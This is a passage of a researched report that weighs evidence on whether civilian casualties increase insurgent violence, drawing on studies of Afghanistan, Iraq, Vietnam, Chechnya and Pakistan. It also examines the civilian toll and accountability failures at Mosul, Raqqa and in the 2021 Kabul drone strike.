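Political support is the hardest of these to study. A quarrel between President Karzai and Washington affected every Afghan district at once, so researchers cannot measure its effect by comparing districts.

An attack that kills civilians may also kill insurgents, which tends to reduce violence. Condra and colleagues call this the capacity effect and expect it to last only until the insurgents replace the people they lost. Bombing a house sets off all these effects at once, but researchers can usually estimate only some of them.

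### Attacks after ISAF harmed Afghans

Condra and colleagues used the tracking cell's records from January 2009 to March 2010, which listed 4,077 civilians killed or wounded in 2,118 incidents. Insurgents had caused most of these casualties. The researchers matched districts with similar past trends in violence, then compared later violence in those where ISAF had harmed more civilians with later violence in those where it had harmed fewer. In July 2010 they reported that a typical ISAF incident, with two civilian casualties, led to six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

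The four researchers found no immediate jump in attacks, which they took as evidence against the loss of tips as an explanation. Attacks instead rose over the longer term, including those with roadside bombs. Shapiro, one of the four, told an audience in Washington that casualties in one district had no effect on violence in neighboring districts, according to RFE/RL. This is evidence against the idea that news of distant deaths drives recruitment, and it leaves revenge as the most likely explanation.

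The researchers connected the result to the Pashtun social code, under which a dishonoured man must avenge himself or lose his standing. But a duty of revenge should apply no matter who did the killing, and they found a weaker reaction to deaths that insurgents caused. They may also have been too quick to dismiss the loss of tips as an explanation. If a village stopped talking to patrols for several months, insurgents could plant more bombs during that time, and the records would look much the same as if the villagers had joined the fight.

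The tracking cell's patchy records are another weakness. If ISAF recorded a larger share of the civilian casualties it caused in districts where it had more soldiers, and insurgents attacked more there because they had more targets, some of the link could come from the record-keeping.

### What Afghan villagers thought

*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) studied opinions instead of attacks. It surveyed 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces, where a stranger's direct questions about the Taliban could put people in danger and would probably not get honest answers, so interviewers asked how strongly people supported policies such as prison reform. They told some people, chosen at random, that ISAF backed the policy, and told others that the Taliban did. Any drop in support when ISAF's name was attached to a policy measured hostility to ISAF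 without anyone having to admit to it.

Villagers who reported harm from ISAF supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, but harm from the Taliban did not make people support ISAF. An ISAF spokesman had complained of the same imbalance in 2010, saying that Taliban bombings drew little protest while an accidental killing by ISAF brought "riots in the streets".

The random assignment makes the measure of opinion trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the harm changed anyone's opinion, because the harm itself wasn't assigned at random. ISAF fought most in places where the Taliban were strong, and people there may have disliked foreign troops already. Respondents who favour the Taliban also have little reason to tell an interviewer that the Taliban hurt their families. The survey also recorded only sympathies, which may never lead to an attack.

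Civilians can also cooperate with forces they don't support. Someone may report a bomb outside his house because he wants it gone, and still want the foreign troops to leave. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues used declassified military records from Afghanistan and found that civilians gave the security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed them.

### Tips in Iraq

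The strongest evidence that civilians withhold information comes from Iraq. In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Shapiro followed the country's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. They counted 168,730 insurgent attacks from military reports and took data on civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit that gathers press reports and hospital and morgue figures.

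Their method relies on the randomness of what weapons hit. Whether a stray bullet enters a house while someone is standing at the window is mostly luck, so the number of civilians killed in a given week should have little connection to the insurgents' plans. The records fit this assumption. The number of attacks in a district one week had a correlation of 0.95 with the number the next week, while for deaths caused by the American-led Coalition the correlation was only 0.04.

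Condra and Shapiro then compared week-to-week changes in civilian deaths with later changes in attacks. Attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians while attacking troops. To check that this was more than a correlation, they tested whether present changes in attacks were associated with future changes in deaths, and found no such pattern.

The effect varied by type of attack. Rifle ambushes and roadside bombs expose insurgents to neighbours who might report them, and these attacks followed the general pattern, rising after the Coalition killed civilians. Attacks fell when they involved rockets and similar weapons, which are easier to fire unseen from a distance. If anger alone drove the attacks, both kinds should have increased.

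This finding calls for caution for several reasons. It is hard to apply to the Afghan countryside because the effect came from the more urban half of Iraq's districts and ran the other way in the rest. Condra and Shapiro had no detailed figures on troop numbers. In one test they found "some reason for concern" that troops killed more civilians when they expected more attacks, although the concern eased when they dropped 693 unusual observations. They state in their abstract that the reaction against the Coalition was absent in districts with a mixed population, but their main regression shows it clearly only in those districts.

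Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, measured the missing step using newly declassified counts of the tips that Iraqis gave to Coalition forces. Tips fell after Coalition forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed them. The version published in 2021 covers thirteen provinces over sixty weeks from June 2007, a much shorter period and much larger areas than the study of attacks. Nobody has comparable data on tips to the insurgents, so we don't know whether residents who stopped informing the Coalition stayed silent or began to help the insurgents.

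This is still the clearest support for the claim that an army receives less information when it harms civilians. It is also consistent with the tips that the marines in Garmsir received after holding their fire.

### How many attacks does one incident add?

Condra and Shapiro published enough detail to work one estimate through. Besides comparing weekly changes, they sorted the weeks in each district into groups with similar recent violence and made comparisons within each group. By this matching method, each civilian whom the Coalition killed led to 0.16 additional attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. The median incident killed two civilians, and the average district had 277,238 residents, or about 2.77 units of 100,000:

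0.16 × 2 × 2.77 ≈ 0.9 additional attacks

The average district had about six attacks a week, so one incident would raise that by roughly 15 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first number runs from 0.08 to 0.24, which implies 0.4 to 1.3 additional attacks. Attacks stayed higher for two to five weeks, so the full effect could be larger.

Their main regression, which compares weekly changes across the whole country, gives 0.0027 instead of 0.16. The same multiplication then gives 0.015 additional attacks per incident, or one for every 67. Even the top of that estimate's range, about 0.03, is far below the bottom of the matching estimate's range.

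Part of the gap comes from the choice of districts, because the matched comparison left out many quiet weeks in which a death might have changed little. But when Condra and Shapiro restricted the regression to weeks with above-average violence, the results were only somewhat stronger, so quiet places cannot explain a sixtyfold difference. Either method's confidence interval, read alone, makes the answer look much more certain than it is.

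The Afghan estimate also changed. Less than a month after the July 2010 paper, Shapiro said that avoiding two incidents would prevent one attack over six weeks, a twelfth of the original figure. In a revised version of the paper, the estimate was one attack per incident.

| Estimate | Additional attacks per typical incident | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, July 2010 paper | 6 | Six weeks |
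| Afghanistan, revised paper | 1 | Six weeks |
| Afghanistan, Shapiro's talk in August 2010 | 0.5 | Six weeks |
| Iraq, matching | 0.9 | One week |
| Iraq, regression | 0.015 | One week |

All five figures are above zero, which supports McChrystal's general claim. None is close to the fifty recruits in the field manual's illustration, although the five figures are for attacks rather than recruits.

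Shapiro also said his results meant that avoiding ten average incidents in Helmand would prevent six attacks and one American casualty. He argued that commanders therefore did not have to choose between protecting Afghans and protecting Americans. But his figures leave out any soldiers who were hurt because they had to forgo air support.

### Bombing in Vietnam

The studies of Afghanistan and Iraq measure the effects of civilian deaths in fighting that was already under way, whereas McChrystal's directive limited the decision to bomb at all. The best evidence on that decision comes from Vietnam, where Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a quirk in a calculation that worked almost like an experiment.

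American officials rated the security of South Vietnamese hamlets with a computer program. It combined answers to 169 questions into a score between 1 and 5, but printed only the nearest whole number. Air force planners used the printed number as one factor in choosing each week's targets. A hamlet that scored 3.49 was almost identical to one that scored 3.51, but the planners saw a 3 and a 4, and they were more likely to bomb the hamlet rated 3. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just either side of such cut-offs, which let them separate the effect of the bombs from the condition of the hamlet beforehand. During a trial in 1969, the computer produced scores that nobody distributed, and the cut-offs made no difference.

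Bombing helped the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong. Compared with no bombing, the average amount made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad. This is a large effect, since only 38 percent of the sample had one. The probability of an attack on local forces, officials or civilians rose by 9 points, and activity by the insurgents' political branch rose by 25 points.

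In the same places, the South Vietnamese government's local officials became 25 percentage points less likely to collect taxes, and fewer people took part in civic groups outside the communist movement. This is the best measurement of lost political support in any of these studies, and it suggests that counting attacks alone understates the damage.

The targeting system made matters worse. After a bombing, the hamlet's security deteriorated and its next score fell. The planners therefore had data on the harm they were causing, but under the program a lower score made another bombing more likely.

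Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between a US Marine region and a US Army region. The Marines lived among villagers and funded local projects, while the Army relied more on firepower. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there thought better of the Americans. The two services may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rounding.

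The bombing of Vietnam was also very different from dropping a single guided bomb in Helmand. American aircraft dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, including napalm and cluster bombs. The study measures bombing near hamlets but doesn't count who died, so it can't separate anger over dead civilians from other reactions to the bombs.

### Air strikes in Afghanistan

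Jason Lyall tried to make that separation in *Bombing to Lose?*, a working paper on Afghanistan. He used US Air Force records from 2006 to 2011, which covered nearly 23,000 air strikes and low passes meant to frighten insurgents. He compared later insurgent attacks around each bombed place with those around similar places that aircraft had left alone. Attacks increased around the bombed places and stayed higher for at least 90 days.

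Civilian casualties explained little of the increase in insurgent attacks after air strikes. Lyall argues that insurgents attacked after a strike to show local people that the bombing had not beaten them. If he is right, a strike that kills only fighters may provoke nearly as much violence as one that also kills civilians. In that case, limiting air strikes would still have reduced attacks, but making them more accurate would not have, and McChrystal's reason for the limits would be partly wrong.

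This conflicts with the finding that civilian casualties caused by ISAF led to revenge. The poor records of civilian deaths may explain some of the disagreement. Another possible reason is that Lyall studied only air strikes, while Condra and colleagues included checkpoint shootings and other incidents in which there was often no insurgent to kill. Afghans could plausibly have reacted differently to the two, but neither study shows whether they did.

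### Shelling in Chechnya and drones in Pakistan

Lyall also produced the best-known evidence against the commanders' claim. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), he examined Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005. Russian soldiers fired at irregular intervals under a policy of random harassment and were often drunk, so Lyall argued that they hit villages almost at random. He paired shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled and compared how insurgent attacks changed after the shelling. Attacks from the shelled villages fell by about 24 percent relative to the others. Heavier destruction and more deaths did not reverse the result.

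Because drunken gunners fired haphazardly, the shelling resembled a random experiment, and the study's design is at least as convincing as those used for Afghanistan and Iraq. Its results rule out a general law that killing civilians produces more insurgents. Attacks may have fallen because villagers who feared more shells pressed the fighters to stay away, or because the fighters lost the food and shelter they depended on. But the study covers only a short period after each shelling, and fear may suppress attacks for a time without winning anyone over to the government.

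The Chechen result offers little help to an ISAF commander, because firing at villages at random violates the duty of distinction. Victims in Afghanistan also had more ways to respond than the Chechens did. They could appeal to President Karzai or withhold the help that foreign troops needed to find bombs. In Iraq, American soldiers tried a milder form of coercion, bulldozing farmers' fruit groves near the village of Dhuluaya. Condra and Shapiro cite a journalist's account in which an officer told a local delegation that this was punishment for not informing on the resistance.

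Studies of American drones in Pakistan had results similar to Lyall's in Chechnya. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), found fewer and less deadly militant attacks in areas and weeks with drone strikes. Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore, in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), compared areas inside and outside the drone programme's reach and also found a substantial fall in violence. They attributed it partly to constant surveillance, which made militants afraid to move, communicate or trust one another.

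Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, noted that debates about drones often rested on untested claims about how civilians would react. These studies do not isolate that reaction either, because they measure the combined effect of everything a drone campaign did, including killing commanders and bomb-makers. According to a data set that Dell and Querubin cite, about a quarter of those killed in the strikes were civilians, so most strikes presumably did some damage to the militants. Civilian deaths could have increased violence while the loss of fighters reduced it by more. That would be compatible with the Afghan results, and the campaign as a whole would still have reduced attacks.

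Drones in Pakistan also flew where no patrols depended on friendly villagers, and their operators could usually wait to strike, while ISAF's aircraft often had to act within minutes. The capacity effect is likely to be strongest when an aircraft has watched a particular man for days, and weakest when it bombs a compound because someone fired from a window.

### Wars between states

Most of the mechanisms weaken when two regular armies fight each other. A state can conscript soldiers whether or not they are angry. A family far behind the front cannot easily take revenge on the crew that launched a missile. Regular armies also find each other's tanks and guns largely with aircraft, satellites and radar, so they depend less on tips from civilians.

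Of the effects of killing civilians, the loss of political support applies most clearly to wars without an insurgency. Civilian deaths strained NATO during the Kosovo war, although it faced no insurgency there, and a state that relies on foreign weapons has to consider what its suppliers will tolerate. Bombing may also harden the enemy population's resolve. Dell and Querubin open their study by quoting Tran Quang Co, a Vietnamese official who recalled that his people had never been as united as they were under American bombing. He had reasons to remember it that way, and none of these studies measures whether a state under attack fights harder because its civilians are dying.

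Wars between states can also turn into insurgencies. The 2003 invasion of Iraq began as a war between two armies, but within a year American troops needed tips from civilians who lived near the places they had bombed. An army that expects to hold territory after an invasion has a practical reason to spare civilians there from the first day.

The legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply where commanders have no such military reason to spare civilians. They bind an armoured division in the same way as a patrol in Helmand. Neither these rules nor Walzer's moral argument requires proof that the victims' relatives would retaliate. But McChrystal's military argument for going further than the law depends on that reason. Without it, a commander in a war between states who wants to spare a farmhouse he could lawfully bomb has to justify the added risk to his soldiers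 in some other way.

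## Why did the Afghan lessons not carry over to Mosul and Raqqa?

The next large American air campaign began in August 2014, before ISAF's mission had ended. It targeted Islamic State, a jihadist group that already held much of eastern Syria when it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, that June. This time the United States left most of the ground fighting to local partners and led a coalition that supplied aircraft, artillery and advisers. Iraqi forces retook Mosul between October 2016 and July 2017. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance, took Raqqa, the group's capital in Syria, in October 2017.

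Both cities were full of people who could not get out. More than a million civilians lived in Mosul, and the Iraqi government, fearing a mass flight, told families to stay at home. Islamic State took thousands of civilians with it when it retreated, and packed hundreds of families into schools and government buildings to deter air strikes. In Raqqa its fighters tunnelled between houses, hung canopies over the streets to block the view from above, and forced residents into front-line positions. According to Airwars, a London organisation that monitors civilian harm, the coalition used more than 29,000 munitions in Mosul.

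### How many civilians died

The coalition accepted responsibility for 326 civilian deaths in Mosul and 178 in Raqqa. Outside counts were several times higher, but they did not all measure the same thing.

| City | Who counted | Civilians killed | Whose attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | Coalition | 326 | Coalition |
| Mosul | Airwars | 1,168 | Coalition |
| Mosul | Associated Press | At least 3,200 | Coalition and Iraqi forces |
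| Mosul | Iraqi prime minister | 1,260 | All sides |
| Mosul | Associated Press | 9,000 to 11,000 | All sides |
| Raqqa | Coalition | 178 | Coalition |
| Raqqa | Amnesty International and Airwars | 641 verified, 1,600 estimated | Coalition |

The coalition relied on drone footage, cameras on its weapons and what pilots had seen. Airwars compares local news, social media, reports by private organisations and official statements, then grades each allegation. The Mosul figure in Airwars' *UK Inquiry into Mosul and Raqqa* (2018) includes only deaths graded "fair" or "confirmed", but it is more than three times the coalition's figure for the same attacks.

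The Associated Press (AP) combined several such databases with a list of 9,606 names from Mosul's morgue. Its investigation, published in The Times of Israel as *9,000-plus died in battle for Mosul*, confirmed that about 4,200 of the people listed were civilians killed in the battle. The rest probably included some Islamic State fighters, so the AP's highest total is its least certain. Amnesty International's *Iraq* (2017) called that total consistent with its own findings and compared it with the coalition's figure of 326. The coalition's figure covers only deaths it caused, so the AP's figure of 3,200 is a fairer comparison than its total for all sides, though the 3,200 still include people killed by Iraqi fire.

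For Raqqa, Amnesty International and Airwars gathered 1,000 names and verified 641 deaths on the ground, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). They estimated 1,600 deaths in total, but the verified deaths alone are more than three times the coalition's figure.

### Two snipers in al-Jadida

On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service began an assault on part of al-Jadida, a district of western Mosul. Two Islamic State snipers fired on its soldiers from the second storey of a house. An Iraqi observer asked for an air strike, and his battalion and brigade commanders approved the request.

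According to *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* by Isler (2017), the American general who investigated the strike, the request then went to a strike cell, a remote control room in the city of Erbil. Staff there checked intelligence on the enemy and past reports of where civilians lived. They chose a GBU-38, a 500-pound guided bomb, with a delayed fuse to confine the blast to the second floor. The officer in charge approved the strike, the sixth of 81 that day in support of the Iraqi unit.

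The bomb hit at 8:24 and the house collapsed. It killed the snipers, 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four people next door. Witnesses reported another 36 people whom Isler could not account for. Islamic State had driven families from their homes nearby, and a well-known neighbour had invited them in.

Isler concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had stored at the back of the second storey, and that these were at least four times as powerful as the bomb. The bomb alone should have damaged no more than a fifth of the building. Technicians found chemical residues that did not match the bomb, a GBU-38, and a crater some way from where it had struck. Survivors told the AP that Islamic State had put no explosives in the house. The physical evidence supports Isler on this point, although the coalition's own team collected it.

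The coalition's file on the allegation, which Airwars (2022) published, records widely differing early death tolls. The Iraqi military reported 61 dead and blamed Islamic State, civil defence workers at the scene counted at least 137 bodies, and Airwars gave a range of 230 to 520.

Isler found the strike lawful because the officer who approved it did not know about the civilians and could not have predicted the second explosion. Not knowing would have been a weaker defence under the Afghan directives, because Petraeus had generally required commanders to rule out the presence of civilians, and Allen had required them to presume that civilians were present in inhabited places. In al-Jadida, coalition drones had watched Islamic State force families out of their homes, so those families must have been sheltering somewhere else.

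A commander following Allen's 2012 order on bombing homes might still have approved the strike, because the snipers were hitting Iraqi soldiers, but he would first have had to rule out other means. Isler justified the strike largely by the need to seize the sector, and in his summary he did not discuss whether the Iraqis could have waited or gone around the house.

After the strike, the coalition and the Iraqis stopped the offensive for three weeks. Iraqi special forces received orders to stop requesting strikes on buildings and to request them on nearby gardens and roads instead. Advisers and Iraqi officers renamed the WhatsApp group they used to coordinate strikes from "killing daesh 24/7", using an Arabic acronym for Islamic State, to "scaring daesh 24/7". Iraqi officers told the AP that when the battle resumed they fought just as before, and the group went back to its old name. International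 pressure had briefly produced something close to Allen's limit on bombing homes.

### Approval closer to the front

The Pentagon had loosened its control of strikes in late December 2016, after the Iraqi advance stalled. More ground commanders could call in aircraft, with less oversight. By the AP's tally, coalition and Iraqi fire killed at least 576 civilians between 17 October and 19 February, or about 32 a week. From then until mid-July, it killed nearly 2,400, or about 115 a week.

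The looser rules probably contributed to the increase, but its timing doesn't match the rule change exactly. The rules changed two months before the first period ended, and the second period began as the fighting moved into western Mosul, where Islamic State had concentrated the people it took with it. Even before the rules changed, strikes had been killing many more civilians than the coalition recorded.

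Two Iraqi commanders and a coalition officer approved the al-Jadida strike, and none of them knew who was in the house. A more senior officer would have helped only by asking a question the other three had not.

### What the coalition could not see from the air

When someone alleged that a strike had killed civilians, coalition staff looked for a matching strike in their logs and then reviewed the video. They rejected most allegations from outside the coalition. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested this process on the ground for *The Uncounted* (The New York Times, 2017).

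They chose the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara, south of Mosul, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in the east of the city. In these areas they visited all 103 sites that air strikes had hit while Islamic State was in control. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, searched the debris for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and studied satellite images. They then gave the coordinates to Air Force analysts, who found that 30 of the sites lay within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's log.

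Six of those 30 strikes had together killed at least 21 civilians. Allowing for errors of up to 600 metres in the log raised the number of strikes to 65, and 15 of those had together killed at least 54 civilians. By either measure, roughly one strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157.

The two rates differ by a factor of 31, but they cover different sets of strikes, so the ratio doesn't show what share of deadly strikes the coalition missed. Khan and Gopal picked populated places, while the coalition's figure includes strikes in open country. Their sample also left out western Mosul and everything after December 2016, when the toll was probably worse. Qaiyara offers a closer comparison. Forty air strikes hit about one square mile there, and 13 of them killed 43 civilians. The coalition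 acknowledged one death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force acknowledged none.

Inaccurate strike logs were part of the problem. An Air Force captain told the reporters that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. According to its log, the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but a video the coalition itself had posted showed a direct hit on the plant.

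Khan and Gopal also traced a September 2015 strike that killed four members of Basim Razzo's family in Mosul. An intelligence source had apparently confused his house with a nearby building that Islamic State had once used. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days and recorded men opening a gate, but no women or children outdoors. Analysts took this to confirm that the house was a headquarters, although women in the city rarely went out under Islamic State's rule. They reversed Allen's presumption that a compound was civilian.

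The coalition decided within weeks that it had probably killed civilians in Razzo's house, but it did not tell him for more than a year. It left the deaths out of its public total, an omission a spokesman attributed to an "administrative oversight".

Khan (2021) obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential military assessments of alleged civilian harm through records requests and lawsuits. Investigators had visited the site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. Only a quarter of the assessments included any further review, recommendation or lesson. Officials had dismissed one report of deaths in Mosul's Zerai neighbourhood after watching 82 seconds of video. Khan established that 16 civilians had died there, and the Pentagon accepted this in 2020.

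The same thing happened around Raqqa, according to RAND, a research organisation the Pentagon commissioned to study the battle. *Civilian Casualties*, a copy of RAND's summary from the Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, describes a strike on a former school. Officials saw no clear sign of civilians in pictures of the rubble and rejected the reports of deaths. Human Rights Watch visited the school and collected the names of 40 people who had died.

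### Lessons that stayed on paper

JCOA had set out the Afghan lessons in a 2013 paper for the Joint Staff. RAND found that the emphasis on sparing civilians at Raqqa was "quite clear and strong" at every level of command. That kind of emphasis had apparently helped McChrystal in Afghanistan, but it was not enough at Raqqa because commanders lacked the means to find out what was going wrong.

RAND's Michael McNerney said the Department of Defense had "exactly zero permanent staff" whose main job was preparing the military to reduce civilian harm. At the time of the al-Jadida strike in Mosul, two officers at a base in Kuwait handled every allegation from Iraq and Syria, and the team later grew to seven. In Afghanistan, ISAF's tracking cell had kept its records, though flawed, in one spreadsheet, but the records on Raqqa were spread over several servers, and one official had to fly to another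 country to fetch a database.

Staff turnover may also have contributed, since ISAF's mission ended in 2014 and officers change posts every few years. The evidence for this is indirect. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) found in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* that the military's dealings with aid and human rights organisations were "far too dependent on personalities", and such arrangements tend to lapse when people leave.

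But losing people cannot be the whole explanation, because the Pentagon still had access to Larry Lewis, the lead analyst on the 2010 study. According to the Department of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a review in December 2017 of civilian casualties from American air and artillery strikes in the Middle East and Africa since 2015. Lewis joined the research team and tried to find common causes across the military's assessments. He told Khan that almost all of his findings had disappeared from the final report.

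The disagreement was about misidentification, which JCOA had found to be the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The 2018 review concluded that the guidance for identifying targets was sufficient and did not add to the risk. Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon review of civilian casualties resulting from United States operations* points to a footnote in which two members of the team, including Lewis, dissented and cited the 2013 paper. They warned that with few troops on the ground, the military would probably undercount its own misidentifications.

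Misidentification appeared in only 4 percent of the cases in the Pentagon's files. At the strike sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Her sites were not a random sample, so the true share is uncertain. But video of a collapsed house rarely shows whether the people underneath were fighters, and if nobody visits the site, a mistaken strike stays in the record as a successful one. A larger staff working from the same files would still have drawn the wrong lesson.

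The review did recognise some of these weaknesses. It recommended that the Joint Staff consider a standard process for reviewing casualties across the combatant commands, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon review calls for changes* (2019). It also found that reports from outside the military accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon had identified between 2015 and 2017. In Afghanistan, too, the military had learned about much of the harm it caused from its critics.

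### Self-defence for a partner on the attack

American troops may use force to defend others as well as themselves. At Raqqa, this included defending SDF fighters who were attacking a fortified city. When snipers pinned the fighters down, they asked for air support, and American planners often had only minutes to look for civilians. CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* reports that RAND drew attention to these "self-defense" strikes and how little time there was to plan them.

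In Afghanistan, the self-defence exception mainly served patrols in trouble. Troops fighting through a defended city are under fire for much of the day, so the same exception can cover most of a battle. ISAF had faced a smaller version of this problem at Kunduz in 2009 and tightened its guidance afterwards.

The SDF would often rather have a whole building bombed than lose more of its dwindling force searching it for one sniper. In Afghanistan, McChrystal could tell his own platoons to wait or go around a house. The coalition could refuse a partner's request for a bomb, but it could not order the partner to take the risk instead.

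Khan found misidentification just as often in strikes the military had planned far in advance, so haste was not the only cause. In March 2016 officials prepared to bomb a suspected chemical weapons plant in Yabisat, an industrial neighbourhood of Mosul. They had weeks of surveillance and information from a captured operative. Their video showed ten children playing near the target, but they classed the children as "transient" and assumed they would be gone at night. A representative of the US Agency for International Development objected that the children and their parents probably lived there. Military officials dismissed her concerns, and the strike killed 21 people who had sat down to dinner together.

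### Was it simply a harder war?

Commanders attributed the deaths to Islamic State's decision to fight among trapped civilians. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. reconsiders its responsibility for civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria* reports that American forces accused the group of filling buildings with people and posting snipers on the roofs, possibly to attract air strikes. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition during most of both battles, argued that outside groups relied on scant information from questionable sources and could not match the coalition's detailed assessments. He had a point that deaths are hard to count from a distance, but this was also true of the coalition's own counts.

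A slower campaign would have had victims too. The AP attributed about a third of the deaths in Mosul to Islamic State, which also killed residents who tried to escape. Colonel Thomas Veale, a coalition spokesman, said that without the campaign there would have been years or even decades more of "needless death and mutilation". Two men digging bodies out of Mosul's ruins disagreed about whether the battle had been worth it. One said none of it was, but the other, who had recovered hundreds of relatives and neighbours, thought his family now had a better future.

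Battles are also deadlier in cities. Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) attributes the high death tolls largely to the intensity of the assault and the density of the population. American officials have since warned that the restraint they practised against insurgents is neither legally required nor practical in larger wars. *The Human Factor* (2022), however, argues that Mosul and Raqqa also show the harm caused by removing safeguards.

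The harder war explains some of the deaths well. It explains those in Qaiyara and Shura less well, because Khan and Gopal excluded damage from close-quarters ground combat there. They could find no Islamic State target near about half of the deadly strikes in their sample, so human shields cannot explain those deaths.

The coalition's own plan also caused some of the difficulty at Raqqa. RAND found that surrounding the city made escape far more dangerous for residents, and that too few precision strikes before the assault let Islamic State fall back into crowded districts. Baldor reported for the AP that limits on the number of American troops reduced what commanders knew about civilians. RAND stressed that it was not accusing anyone of breaking the law of war, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). Amnesty International did make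 that accusation, arguing that the coalition had known about the human shields long before the battle and should have watched its targets for longer.

The difference in the kind of war probably mattered mainly because it changed commanders' incentives. McChrystal restricted air strikes because his troops lived among Afghans and needed their help. Few Americans patrolled Mosul or Raqqa, and the residents were in no position to offer or withhold tips. No leader pressed the Americans about civilian deaths as President Karzai had. The Iraqi prime minister wanted Mosul back and gave a far lower death toll than the AP did. Razzo had no elders or president to take up his case. He worried that the Iraqi authorities would mistake his family for members of Islamic State, and asked the Americans for a letter saying they were not.

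These incentives help explain why the coalition did so little to find out whom it had killed, even when doing so would not have slowed an assault. The coalition said it lacked the resources to send investigators into Mosul. After the battle, an AP reporter visited the city's morgue six times in six weeks, but the coalition's investigators had never asked for the morgue's records.

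## Where did the 2022 US action plan come from, and what does it require?

In 2018, the year after the battles for Mosul and Raqqa ended, Congress passed a defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 that required the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of a single policy on civilian casualties. The policy had to cover sharing lessons, a public way to report casualties, and regular contact with outside organisations, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026). The Pentagon named the official that October but did not order a draft until January 2020. InterAction, an alliance of American aid organisations, had already held workshops in 2019 to help shape the policy, according to its *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation*. By late 2021 there was still no policy, and press coverage had made two American strikes notorious.

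### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans during the evacuation from Kabul airport. Officers expected another attack, and in the 36 hours before the American strike of 29 August they received more than 60 reports of imminent threats. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. The officers used as many as six drones to watch a compound they linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch. When a white Corolla stopped there, a strike cell in Qatar followed it for eight hours.

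General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, later described the day hour by hour in a briefing, transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). The detail about the computer bag comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

| Time | What the drones showed | What officers made of it |
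|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The car stops at the compound, and a man there hands over a bag | The airport attack had also involved a computer bag |
| 9:35 a.m. | It stops at an aid organisation's office | They did not know whose office it was |
| 11:19 a.m. | Men unload bags and jugs at the office | At about this time, they heard that an Islamic State leader was dropping off supplies |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men load the car at the same office | They took the cargo for explosives |
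| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a compound 3 km from the airport, and a man approaches | They took him for an accomplice |

At 4:53 the cell fired a missile at the parked car. General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, had approved the strike, according to Janes. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for the aid organisation and had come home. The missile killed him, two other men and seven children, three of them under four years old, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC).

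Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath. The official summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), gives the causes as mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no violation of the law of war. He thought the intelligence was probably sound and that the cell had linked it to the wrong house and car. Rockets fired from near the compound where the Corolla had first stopped hit the airport the following day, which is consistent with his view. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the Americans never found the Corolla they were looking for.

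McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, because the cell had watched the car for eight hours. He also said there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning what people at a place normally do. Both statements can be true, because eight hours of video showed where Ahmadi went that day but not that he went to the same office on other days.

Military analysts saw possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and identified three dead children within hours, according to *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023). Senior officials still defended the strike for more than two weeks, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, after The New York Times published its own investigation. As at Azizabad, officials accepted what had happened only after outsiders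 gathered evidence.

### Baghuz, and the order to write a plan

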